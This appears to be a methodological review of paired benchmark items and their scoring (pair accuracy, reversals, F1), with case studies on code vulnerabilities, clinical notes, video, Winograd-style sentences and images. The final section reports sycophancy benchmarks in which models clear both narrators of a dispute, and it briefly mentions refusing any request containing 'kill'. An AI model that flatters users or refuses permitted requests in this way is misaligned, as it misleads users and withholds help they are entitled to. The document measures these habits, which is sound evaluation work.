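StarCoder2 and GPT-4 with two examples score about one point apart on individual items, yet StarCoder2 labels almost every function safe, while GPT-4 labels most of them vulnerable. StarCoder2 probably learned to favor "safe" from its training data, which contained about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one. Favoring "safe" works well on the full PrimeVul test, where safe functions are even more common. StarCoder2 scored 97.0% on that test, and always answering "safe" would have scored 97.3%.

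With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's answers seem to contain a little information about the flaws, since it got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, while random guessing got 128 right and reversed 139. GPT-4 often answered "vulnerable" for both items in a pair, which hides this information when only correct pairs are counted. Ding and colleagues conclude from the count of correct pairs that even GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was no better than random guessing.

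The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B is similar. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gets almost twice as many pairs right but also reverses six times as many, and the two models' item accuracy is practically the same. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right because it changes its answer more often, though it is no more likely to change it in the right direction.

For this reason, Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of reversals from pair accuracy. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system for finding vulnerabilities, uses the same score. A guesser who flags functions at a fixed rate is as likely to reverse a pair as to get it right, so the expected difference is zero. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval around the difference includes zero.

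This correction is sensible, but with two possible answers it adds nothing to item accuracy. The difference is always twice the item accuracy minus one, so both scores rank models in the same order. Cichoń and Dmitruk advise against reporting any score for single functions on its own, because such scores mainly reflect how often a model answers "vulnerable". Their evidence concerns F1, which combines hits and false alarms differently. Plain accuracy on complete pairs doesn't have this problem, although it also can't show which answer a model gives more often.

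For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts in a pair agreed more often than they would if the model answered independently at its usual rate. The separate outcomes show this, but item accuracy does not. The system that answers "yes" to colour and "no" to number has the same pattern. Something in the code that both versions share makes the model call them both vulnerable or both safe.

It is less clear that the models should do much better. Whether a function is safe can depend on the rest of the program, for instance on whether other code has already checked its input. In such cases, even an expert who sees only the function may have to give both versions the same verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk have no human scores for these pairs, so nobody knows how many are solvable.

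### A bias that improves one score and ruins another

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flagged items that are really faulty, and the share of faulty items that the system flags. On a test with equal numbers of faulty and correct items,

F1 = 2H/(1 + H + F).

A system that flags everything has H = F = 1 and an F1 of 2/3, but its pair accuracy is zero. In the earlier example, system Y has a higher F1 than system X (0.71 versus 0.69), but its pair accuracy is lower (29% versus 48%) if the answers are independent.

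Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found this with medical records. They used four test sets, two in English and one each in Chinese and Japanese. Each pair contains a correct clinical note and a copy with one wrong sentence, such as one that names the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. Fifteen openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, judged each note separately. Every model judged each test set four times, using two prompts and two ways of generating text.

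For 13 of the 15 models, mean pair accuracy over all test sets and runs was below 25%, the score expected from tossing a coin for each note. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B with 28.0% and UltraMedical 70B with 25.7%. Zhang and Beheshti give a lower chance level of 22.9% for the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes contain an error, which is the expected score for flagging notes at random at that same rate. Tossing a coin would still give an expected 25% on that set, since every pair contains one note with an error and one without. The 13 models are below chance by either figure.

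A model can score below 25% and still have some ability to tell the notes apart. MedGemma 27B got 23.1% of the pairs right, but on average it flagged 61.2% of the faulty notes and 44.0% of the correct ones, whereas random guessing would flag both equally often. Gemma 3-4B barely distinguished the two. It flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes and 92.8% of the correct ones, and got 4.6% of the pairs right.

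Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, models that flagged more notes tended to have a higher F1 (correlation +0.85) and a lower pair accuracy (−0.49). On MS-Test, the largest set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) also had the three lowest pair accuracies, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Choosing a model by F1 would therefore have selected one of the worst at telling a faulty note from a correct one.

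The two scores sometimes rank models similarly. On the English part of MedErrBench, another of the sets, models with a higher F1 tended to get more pairs right, and two of the three best models by F1 were also among the three best by pair accuracy. The effect of bias on a ranking depends on how much the models differ in bias and in ability.

The direction of the bias can also change with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Seven models leaned towards "error" under a neutral prompt and towards "no error" under a cautious one on at least one test set. Averaging over prompts and languages can therefore make a model look balanced when it is strongly biased in each run.

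As in the code study, models gave the same answer to both items in a pair more often than they would have if they had judged each item independently. Pair accuracy averaged 73% of the product H(1 − F) and was below that product in all 60 combinations. On the Japanese set, some of this may come from the test itself, because its 190 pairs share only 105 correct notes. A model that wrongly flags one of those notes fails every pair that contains it.

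Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model from 2025, on MS-Test. It got 42.3% of the pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Its F1 was 0.66, about what a system would get by flagging every note.

### TwinPast and pairs with more than two options

When an item has more than two options, two different answers can be one right and one wrong, and the same answer twice can be wrong both times, so the identity linking item accuracy to repeated answers no longer holds. TwinPast, the benchmark Yang and colleagues built after auditing streaming video tests, offers another way to separate the outcomes.

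TwinPast contains 350 pairs of videos. The two videos in a pair show different earlier events but end with identical footage, which lasts 37 seconds on average, and they share the same question and options. In one pair, somebody puts the lid on a pink container before putting the lid on a white tub in one video, and does so in the reverse order in the other. Both videos then move to the same scene of food preparation, and the question is which lid went on first. A system that relies only on the recent footage and the text cannot tell the two videos apart. Other questions concern the identity or former state of an object, the number of times something happened, or a combination of several events.

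Yang and colleagues split pair accuracy into two factors. D is the share of pairs in which the system gives two different valid answers. C is the share of those pairs in which both answers are right. Multiplying them gives

pair accuracy = D × C.

They also calculate S, which is pair accuracy minus the share of reversals. The table shows some of their results and the expected scores of a guesser who picks uniformly among the options.

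| System | Items right | Pairs right | D | C | Reversed | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 91.4 |
| People, with replay | 93.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 0.3% | 88.0 |
| People, watching once | 79.7% | 65.4% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 71.3% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, 64 frames | 66.9% | 42.6% | 56.9% | 74.9% | 3.4% | 39.1 |
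| ReKV | 56.7% | 27.4% | 36.3% | 75.6% | 3.4% | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, last 4 frames | 41.0% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 23.9% | 3.7% | −0.6 |
| Uniform guessing | 40.4% | 17.8% | 59.6% | 29.9% | 17.8% | 0.0 |

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime was the best of eleven streaming systems. It gave different answers in slightly fewer pairs than a guesser would, but when its answers differed, both were usually right. Most of the other streaming systems showed the same pattern with lower values of D. The nine systems with D above 2% gave the same answer twice in 82% to 89% of the pairs they failed.

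The standard version of the same model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, got 82.9% of the pairs right, almost 34 points more than the realtime version. It changed its answer between the two items in 89.1% of pairs (D), and got 93.0% of those pairs right (C). If the realtime version had matched that D but kept its own C of 86.0%, it would have got 76.7% of pairs right. So about 28 of the 34 points come from the standard version changing its answer more often. If the calculation adjusts C first, the figure is about 30 points.

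Gemini 4 Argon scored three points above people with replay, a reference based on only two people. Gemini is harder to compare with the streaming systems, because it received each complete video along with the question. The streaming systems received the question only at the end and had to remember the events without knowing which would matter. The late question probably isn't the main reason for their low scores, because seven of them were also tested with the video and question together, and none got more than 48.9% of the pairs right.

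Some systems choose their words partly at random, so their answers can differ even when the inputs are identical. In one test, DeepSeek-Flash received only the last four frames of each video, which are the same for both videos in a pair. It still gave different valid answers in 46 of the 350 pairs. It got both videos right in 11 of these and swapped the two correct answers in 13.

Subtracting reversals removes this effect. Suppose a system receives identical inputs for both videos and each time independently chooses option A with probability a and option B with probability b. If A is correct for one video and B for the other, the probability of getting both right is ab, and so is the probability of a reversal. The expected value of S is therefore zero for any preference and any number of options. With 64 frames from the whole video, DeepSeek-Flash got 149 pairs right and reversed 12, a difference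 that random variation can't explain. Qwen3-VL-8B always produces the same output for the same input in this test, and with four recent frames it scored 42.0% on items and exactly zero on pairs.

Subtracting reversals can also lower a system's score for consistently misreading a question. In one pair, the question is whether an oven door was open or closed at the end of a shot. The door goes from open to closed in one video and from closed to open in the other. The streaming system ReKV reversed this pair because it reported the state of the door at the start of each shot. Its answers reflected the difference between the videos but described the wrong moment. S counts this kind of misreading as a bad guess, so it is worth reading the reversals before subtracting them.

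Yang and colleagues also checked whether success on the pairs depends on the events the questions are about. For 175 pairs, annotators marked the parts of the picture that decide the answer, and the researchers covered these with grey rectangles. The rectangles had the same position and timing in both videos, so they could not indicate which answer was correct. As a control, the researchers covered areas of equal size elsewhere.

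| System | Original | Other areas covered | Deciding areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.4% | 90.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 82.9% | 81.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 47.4% | 49.1% | 2.9% |
| OneStreamer | 21.1% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

When the areas that decide the answer were covered, none of the 23 configurations got more than 18.9% of the pairs right, close to the 17.8% that uniform guessing would score on the full benchmark. Covering other areas changed pair accuracy by at most 3.4 points. This is better evidence that models use the relevant objects than the pairing alone, because two videos can differ in ways their makers didn't intend. Models that relied on such differences should have kept more of their score when the relevant objects disappeared.

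### Evidence that a system has but does not use

A system that gives the same answer to both items in a pair may still have detected the difference between them. It may have lost that information before answering, or kept it without using it.

TwinPast provides some evidence of loss. When Yang and colleagues removed the shared ending, so the question came right after the events, the streaming system OneStreamer's pair accuracy rose from 26.3% to 52.3%. When they inserted ten minutes of featureless grey footage instead, MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell from 46.3% to 9.1% and gave the same answer to both videos in 73% of the pairs. An ordinary model that kept every sampled frame in its input lost less than three points.

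In other cases, the evidence was still available. OneStreamer writes text notes about a video and answers partly from those notes. In one video, it noted that a spray bottle went into a box between seconds 2 and 7 and a hairbrush between seconds 7 and 10. When asked which went in earlier, it chose the hairbrush, an error that more memory would not have prevented.

Zhang and Beheshti looked for something similar in the clinical notes by having models quote the text that supported their verdict. In the MS-Test pairs where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the sentence containing the error in the faulty note 69% of the time on average, while a sentence picked at random would be the right one 12.6% of the time. In 38% of these pairs, it also quoted the corresponding sentence of the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti describe this as finding the relevant evidence but failing to judge it.

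The result may also have a simpler explanation. The errors mostly concern diagnoses, treatments and the causes of infections, and the prompt lists these categories. A model that always quotes the sentence with the diagnosis would often quote the right place in both notes without detecting an error in either. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the prominence of such terms may explain part of the result.

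Cichoń and Dmitruk instead trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score the vulnerable version of a function higher than the fixed one. When the two versions were nearly equal in length, the probe ranked them correctly 78% of the time for the median model. They also ranked the versions using six models' written verdicts, and across pairs of all lengths this ranking was correct only 50% to 57% of the time. The activations therefore contain information that the verdicts don't reflect.

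That information may have little to do with security. Fixing a flaw usually means adding code, such as a check on the size of an input, and a probe can learn to recognise such additions. In the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the median probe was right only 55% of the time. The probes were also trained on labelled pairs, which the models did not have when they gave their verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test whether changing the probed activations would change a model's verdict, so whether the models use this information is still unknown.

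## What the flip does not control

Pairing controls for cues that both items share, but not for cues that the edit introduces, such as the size checks that security fixes often add to code.

### Cues that come with the edit

The switched word in a Winograd schema can be such a cue. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, went through the 273 sentences of the original collection, looking for ones that word association alone can settle. One is "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous". Buildings are famous more often than maps are, so a program can choose the building without following the sentence. They judged 13.5% of the sentences to be of this kind and compared how several systems did on these and on the rest:

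| System | Associative sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single language model | 73.0% | 51.7% |
| 14 language models combined | 83.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Knowledge Hunter | 50.0% | 58.3% |

Knowledge Hunter, which searches the web for evidence without using the names of the two candidates, gained nothing from the associations. The language models gained a lot, but few of the sentences are associative. Leaving them out lowers GPT-2's score from 69.2% to 65.7%, so most of its lead over guessing remains.

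Trichelair and colleagues also tried swapping the two candidates. In one sentence, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open. Swapping the names changes the correct answer from Emma to Janie, so the two versions form a flipped pair that differs only in the order of the names. GPT-2 scored 67.9% before the swap and 61.8% after it, and it changed its answer in 63.4% of the pairs. These figures imply that it got both versions right in 46.6% of pairs.

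Swapping the candidates as well as the switched word would give a two-by-two group of sentences, in which no word has a fixed link to either candidate. But swapping the candidates makes sense for only 131 of the sentences, and it often fails for those with strong associations, where it would help most. For example, "Sam broke both his ankles and he's walking with crutches" becomes nonsense if "ankles" and "crutches" trade places.

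Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, scored whole pairs instead. They trained RoBERTa on Winogrande, a large crowd-written collection of similar sentences, and tested it on both collections. They also tested it on sentences with parts removed, which they expected people to be unable to solve.

| What the model saw | Winograd, items | Winograd, pairs | Winogrande, items | Winogrande, pairs |
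|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| The sentence without the two candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Coin tossing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

RoBERTa made 28 errors on 272 sentences, each in a different pair, so its accuracy fell from 89.7% on single sentences to 79.4% on pairs. This drop does not by itself show that the model used shortcuts, because any system with that many errors could have it. Its sentence accuracy was still 89.5% when the researchers left out the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative. Those associations apparently explain none of RoBERTa's score, though they explain part of GPT-2's.

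The mutilated sentences are better evidence of cues. On the Winograd sentences, the model got 40.4% of pairs right without the candidates in the text, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This may overstate the problem, because the model still had to choose between the two candidates. A person who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can probably reconstruct the sentence. The model may also have memorised this example, which appears on many web pages.

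Scoring by pair helps when only one of the two sentences contains a cue, because the system still has to solve the other. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help when both contain one. In one pair, "better" describes Sam's ankles and "unnecessary" describes his crutches, so a program that matches each word to the more likely noun gets both right.

In their tests, the model scored 78.3% on the initial set of 1,267 Winogrande items but 71.5% on the 568 that had a partner. The unpaired items were therefore easier and may contain more cues.

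Their conclusion that language models without training on such sentences perform at random on Winogrande seems too strong. They base it on the best of these models, ALBERT-xxlarge, which got only 20.8% of pairs right. But its item accuracy was 58.7%, so it got both items right in 30 pairs and both wrong in only 5. A guesser would do each about equally often. ALBERT mostly gave the same answer to both items, and when it changed its answer, it was usually right.

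### When edits remove a single-word cue

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out when editing a dataset removes a single-word cue. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature of an item, such as the presence of the word "amazing", makes one answer more likely than the other. Ordinary film reviews don't meet this condition, because "amazing" occurs mostly in positive reviews, although a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic one.

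A simplified case shows how their result works. Suppose that a share a of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. An editor rewrites each of these reviews but leaves that word alone, and the rewriting changes the correct answer with probability s. The share of positive reviews among the edited ones is then

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s.

Among the edited reviews that contain "amazing", the share that are positive is one half only if it was one half before editing or if each edit has a one-half chance of changing the answer. If the share was 80% and every edit changes the answer, it becomes 20%, so "amazing" now predicts a negative review as strongly as it predicted a positive one before.

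The full result also covers edits that add or remove the word. With these edits, an editor could also remove the cue by inserting the word wherever it was missing and deleting it wherever it was present. Nobody can do that for every word in a text, so the paper recommends edits that change the correct answer about half of the time.

The result behind this advice is about the edited items on their own, so the advice matters for anyone who publishes or scores them separately. Flipped pairs seem to violate it, since every edit changes the answer. In a test made of complete pairs, though, a word that the editor leaves alone appears equally often with each answer, so its effect cancels whatever the value of a. Words that the editor adds or removes don't cancel, so the advice still matters for them.

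The researchers examined two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, which asks yes-no questions about a paragraph, many words in the original questions appeared significantly more often with "yes" than with "no", but almost none of the words in the edited questions favoured either answer. For the median word, 43% of the edits had changed the answer. In the film reviews, practically every edit had changed the answer, and the edited reviews contained as many single-word cues as the originals. Some of these cues would cancel if the original and edited reviews were counted together, but the words that make a review positive or negative would not.

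The proof rests on a strong assumption, namely that the presence of a word, the chance that an editor changes it and the chance that the answer changes are all independent. An editor who makes reviews positive by adding "wonderful" violates it at once. Gardner and his co-authors accept that human edits can't meet the assumption, and they treat the result as a guideline. They advise counting words while the editing is under way. If a word occurs in n items and a share p̂ of them have the answer "yes", the test statistic is

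z = (p̂ − ½) / √(¼/n).

A word that occurs in 100 items, 65 of which have the answer "yes", has a z of 3. Among thousands of words, a few will reach 3 by chance, so an author who checks the whole vocabulary needs a higher threshold.

### Pairs that are hard for another reason

A pair can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the difference it is meant to test. So although pairing stops a guesser from scoring well, a low score doesn't show that the system missed that difference.

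The two captions in each Winoground group contain the same words in a different order, so a low score suggests that a model ignores word order. Diwan and colleagues examined the 400 groups and found that many also require other abilities. In 38 groups, the deciding detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, such as the colour of someone's eyes. They labelled 56 groups as having an unusual image and 50 as having an unusual caption, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat.

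Their other three labels are about meaning. The first covers groups that require knowledge or reasoning. For example, a model may have to read the French words for hot and cold, or know that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not. The second covers groups with captions that fit both images or don't quite fit either, like the one about the child with the magnifying glass. The third covers groups that are probably easier than intended, because the shared words don't mean the same thing in both captions. A "banana split" is a dessert, so a model can recognise it without working out how "banana" and "split" relate. At least one label applied to 229 groups, leaving 171 that test mainly what Winoground was designed for.

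CLIP's results on Winoground varied with how the groups were labeled. On the 38 groups labeled visually difficult, its image and group scores were both zero. It beat chance on all three Winoground scores only for the groups with a phrase like "banana split".

In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues had models rank all 800 captions for each image and checked whether the correct one was in the top two. A model can succeed at this without distinguishing the two captions of a group, because both can be in the top two. CLIP succeeded for 47.9% of the images, but LXMERT, another model from the original tests, succeeded for only 6.9%. LXMERT usually can't find the right group, so its failure on Winoground is very weak evidence of how it handles word order.

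Still, the extra difficulties don't fully explain the low scores of the models of that time, which also did badly on the 171 groups without a label. Rewording the captions so that the two no longer consisted of the same words raised CLIP's group score only from 9.50% to 9.75%. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble connecting information from the text with information from the image.

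It would help to give each image a control pair that asks about the same detail in an easier way. If a model can't tell whether a person's eyes are blue or brown, there is little point in asking it about a caption that depends on whose eyes are blue.

### Items unlike anything the system would meet

Even when a pair tests exactly one thing, the result may be a poor guide to how a system performs in ordinary use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this for English-to-German machine translation in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. In the usual test, a researcher takes a correct translation, makes a copy with one error and checks which version the system assigns a higher probability. Each pair involves one comparison, as with grammatical minimal pairs.

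Vamvas and Sennrich deliberately tested for two errors that translation systems practically never make. One is replacing a noun with "Ding", the German for "thing". The other is using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, which people sometimes do when they try to sound correct. For comparison, they included two errors that systems do make. They tested a large translation model and a smaller one trained to imitate it, first with human translations and then with translations from commercial systems. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct version.

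| Error | Large model, human text | Large model, machine text | Small model, human text | Small model, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by "Ding" | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive instead of dative | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Negative prefix "un-" missing | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Clause missing | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

With human text, the small model preferred the wrong case in almost 9% of pairs. The model hardly ever makes this mistake, but a researcher who had only this result might conclude that it often does. The machine-written pairs nearly eliminate this false positive and still detect the missing clauses.

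This happens because human translations are often unlike anything the model would produce. Measured by the model's probabilities, they were roughly three to four times as far from its preferred translation as the machine-written ones. The model then has to choose between two sentences it would never write, so its choice poorly predicts what it does write.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will produce on its own. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how it handles improbable text. They kept a machine translation only if they could check it against the human one, which reduced the test of the wrong genitive from 3,404 pairs to 635. The remaining pairs are probably mostly clear cases, which they consider an advantage for their purpose but which would be a drawback for someone looking for rare failures.

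A flipped pair that asks for an answer is less affected by this problem, because many systems give answers in normal use. But its content can be just as unusual. A failed pair shows that a system can make an error, not how often it will.

### Knowledge that a balanced test ignores

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to balancing altogether. They first argue that it has no natural stopping point. In their example, the short reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each answer, so the reviews form a two-by-two group. But a model trained on them can memorise the four phrases, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good".

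To prevent this, the author would have to balance two-word phrases as well, so that "very good" occurred equally often with both answers. The author would then have to balance longer phrases, and so on. Once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the answer, so a model can't learn the task from it.

The second argument is that the remaining "cues" are often knowledge. People leave most of what they mean unsaid and rely on the reader to fill in what is usual. A person who receives a gift is normally happy, and an elephant is normally taller than a zebra. Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to fall back on such defaults when the text doesn't settle the matter, even though the defaults are sometimes wrong. They think a model should have no default where social stereotypes are concerned.

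Both arguments are about training data and are much weaker when applied to a test. A test doesn't have to teach the system anything. Each item needs a correct answer, so some combination of its parts must predict that answer, and the test measures the ability to work out that combination. A test also doesn't remove a default from the system, because the training data can keep all the ordinary elephants while the test includes as many small elephants as ordinary ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend moving effort from large training sets to large test sets. *Competency Problems* makes the same distinction, noting that the word "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews but that a test of whether a machine understands them has to control for it.

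However, a paired test can still penalise a system for making sensible use of how common each answer is. Suppose two systems sort blurred photographs of bananas into yellow and green, and distinguish the colours equally well (d′ = 2). One uses the fact that 99 of 100 bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow, and answers "green" only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh that. The other ignores how common the colours are. On ordinary photographs, the first is right about 99% of the time and the second 84%. On flipped pairs, where half of the bananas are green, the first gets both photographs right in about 10% of pairs and the second in 71%, assuming independent errors.

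The first system can detect colour, and for most purposes it is the better one. It scores poorly because the blurred photographs leave the colour uncertain. If the photographs were clear enough to give d′ = 6, it would get almost 99% of the pairs right with the same default. Pairs fairly test whether a system uses the evidence only if the evidence is clear, which is one more reason to check that people can solve both items.

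*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, a benchmark for conflicts between what an image shows and what is usually true. It pairs ordinary images with altered versions, in which a bird may have an unexpected number of wings or a product an unusual logo. Given only the altered images, GPT-5 answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for the originals. It gave the answer that would usually be true to 51.3% of the questions about altered images and some other wrong answer to only 2.0%, so its errors were not random.

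This result doesn't mean GPT-5 would ignore half of all unusual details in real photographs. The prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which pushes the model toward the usual answer. Some alterations may also be ambiguous or look artificial. The figures are best read as results from a stress test, which is how Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark.

### When one partner gives away the other

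A system should answer each item without access to its partner, but this can fail in training as well as during the test.

WNLI, a task in the 2018 language benchmark GLUE, is a well-known case. Each item, adapted from a Winograd schema, gives a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and a second sentence that replaces the pronoun with one of the candidates. The system has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The sentence about the trophy can appear once with the claim that the trophy is too big and once with the claim that the suitcase is, and only one of these follows. WNLI's training and development sets shared some sentences, usually with opposite answers, so a model that had memorised its training items repeated the training answers for those sentences and was usually wrong.

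If a share m of the test items have a partner in the training data, a model that repeats the partner's answer and guesses on the rest is expected to score (1 − m)/2. If m is 40%, the expected score is 30%. A model that reversed the memorized answers instead would be expected to score 70%.

Keeping partners on the same side of the split prevents this, but it doesn't help if the whole test has leaked. Publishing a paired benchmark with its answers puts both partners on the web, and a model that has memorised them gets both right. GPT-3's training data, for example, included some of the Winograd questions. The obvious remedy is to use new or private items.

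Showing both items together causes a different problem, because solving one can reveal the answer to the other, as under Winoground's matching rule. PriVE-Bench comes close to testing this. In one condition, models had to compare the original and altered images, shown together under neutral labels, without being told which was the original. The table gives the accuracy for the altered image alone and the change when both images were present, averaged over five kinds of question. The last two columns cover only one of these kinds, questions about expected parts that the altered image lacks.

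| Model | Altered image alone | Change with both images | Missing parts, alone | Missing parts, both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +7.8 | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +0.7 | 62.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | +9.5 | 74.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | +10.1 | 31.9% | 20.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | +4.0 | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | +4.4 | 31.0% | 1.2% |
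| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | +11.4 | 65.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | −8.0 | 46.7% | 27.5% |

Seven of the eight models improved overall, probably because a second image makes an altered count or logo easier to notice. The gains were modest, and every model except GPT-5 did worse on missing parts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the intact object reminds the models of what is normal. The models may also have sometimes answered about the wrong image.

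This experiment measures the effect of letting models compare the two images. It does not test whether they can solve one item by elimination, which would require them to know that the answers differ and to answer for both images. But it does show that presenting partners together changes the task and can make it easier or harder. A benchmark should present partners separately unless people will also use the system to compare two things side by side.

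### Training on pairs

Training on pairs may also improve a model's performance on paired tests. *V-JEPA-LM* includes a controlled comparison. The researchers made training questions by reversing, mirroring or changing the speed of public videos, so that the alteration determines the answer. They then trained two models on sets with the same number of questions from each source and for each answer. One set included each scene at most once. The other kept together questions about the same scene with different answers, and 29% of its questions had such a partner.

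The test pairs showed a clip playing at two speeds at once, with speed ratios not seen in training. The model trained on pairs answered both items correctly in 96.7% of the test pairs, and the other model did so in 84.4%.

Several details suggest that familiarity with the format doesn't explain the improvement. Both models had seen the same kinds of question in the same wording, so neither had an advantage. Each answered questions about one video at a time, so it couldn't exploit the pairing. None of the questions about speed had a partner in either training set, so the improvement must have carried over from other kinds of pair.

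The first model must have answered at least 96.7% of the single items correctly, while the second, with 84.4% of pairs right, can have answered at most 92.2%. The first model's higher pair accuracy therefore can't come only from the same number of errors falling into fewer pairs. But both models averaged 92.1% over six sets of new items, so the paired training probably lowered accuracy elsewhere. On ordinary video benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 4.5 points for questions about changes of state but lowered it by 3.1 points for counting. There was only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap in pair accuracy.

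The same paper includes a larger comparison of how far such training carries over. The altered videos in this comparison were balanced so that each scene was equally likely to appear with each answer, though most had no explicit partner. Adding them to the training of a two-billion-parameter model raised its pair accuracy on Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark by other researchers, only from 51.7% to 54.6%. On Vinoground, which tests the order of events, one pair score rose from 58.4% to 63.2% and the other from 26.0% to 50.8%.

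Familiar questions were not enough for success, even on the paper's own items. After training on the same questions, a model with SigLIP, an encoder that processes each frame separately, scored only 55.7% on the new speed ratios, while the model with V-JEPA, an encoder that represents motion, scored 98.7%. The training therefore seems to have taught a real skill, at least for speed, but one that depends on what the encoder can represent and helps much less with differences that the training did not cover. Once developers train a model on one kind of pair, testing whether the skill is general requires pairs that differ in other ways.

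## Pairs that test for a habit of agreeing, refusing or saying no

A chatbot that tells every user they did nothing wrong gives the same answer regardless of the details, and so does one that refuses every request containing the word "kill". Pairs with opposite correct answers reveal these habits in the same way they reveal a preference for "yes" on questions about photographs. But people disagree more often about who was at fault in a quarrel than about whether a traffic light is red, so the "correct" answers about quarrels need more scrutiny.

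### Both sides of a quarrel

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that isn't warranted. It is hard to recognise from a single answer. If a model's reply to a father is that he was right to shout at his daughter, the reply may be flattery, or it may reflect a general tendency to favour strict parenting.

To separate the two, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents each dispute from both sides. It uses 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Readers had cleared the poster in all of these cases. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's point of view. The tested model sees one version at a time and may answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". Whatever its values, it should clear one narrator and blame the other. Its "moral sycophancy" score is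 the share of pairs in which it clears both.

The eleven models averaged 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest score, 15%, followed by GPT-5 with 22% and GPT-4o with 40%. The seven open models scored between 49% and 68%. Here is what some simple judges would score:

| Judge | Clears both narrators | Sides with one party |
|---|---|---|
| Always clears the narrator | 100% | 0% |
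| Always blames the narrator | 0% | 0% |
| Never gives a verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25% | 50% |
| Judges consistently | 0% | 100% |

A judge that blames everyone gets the same perfect zero as a consistent one. Two versions of a small Llama model that Cheng and colleagues retrained to reduce sycophancy also scored zero, but both failed to give a verdict on most prompts. GPT-5's 22% is close to the score for coin tossing, so we can't tell from this score alone how well it judges disputes. It would help to report all four outcomes, as the studies of code models do.

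The same problem affects a more recent comparison. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to four current models through both the developer interface and the public website. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the developer interface but in only 43.0% on the website, while ChatGPT-5.3 scored 24.2 points higher on the website. Random variation can't explain gaps this large, since three runs on the websites gave the same result for 91.4% of the combinations of model and pair. DeepSeek's website version may be more principled, as Klem and Peters suggest, but its score would also be lower if it were more inclined to blame every narrator.

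Cheng and colleagues also let the models answer freely and found that they emotionally validated both narrators in 60% of pairs. Validating both is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a good mediator might tell both parties that their feelings are understandable. Gemini 1.5 Flash validated both in 52% of pairs but cleared both in only 15%.

### What else changes with the narrator

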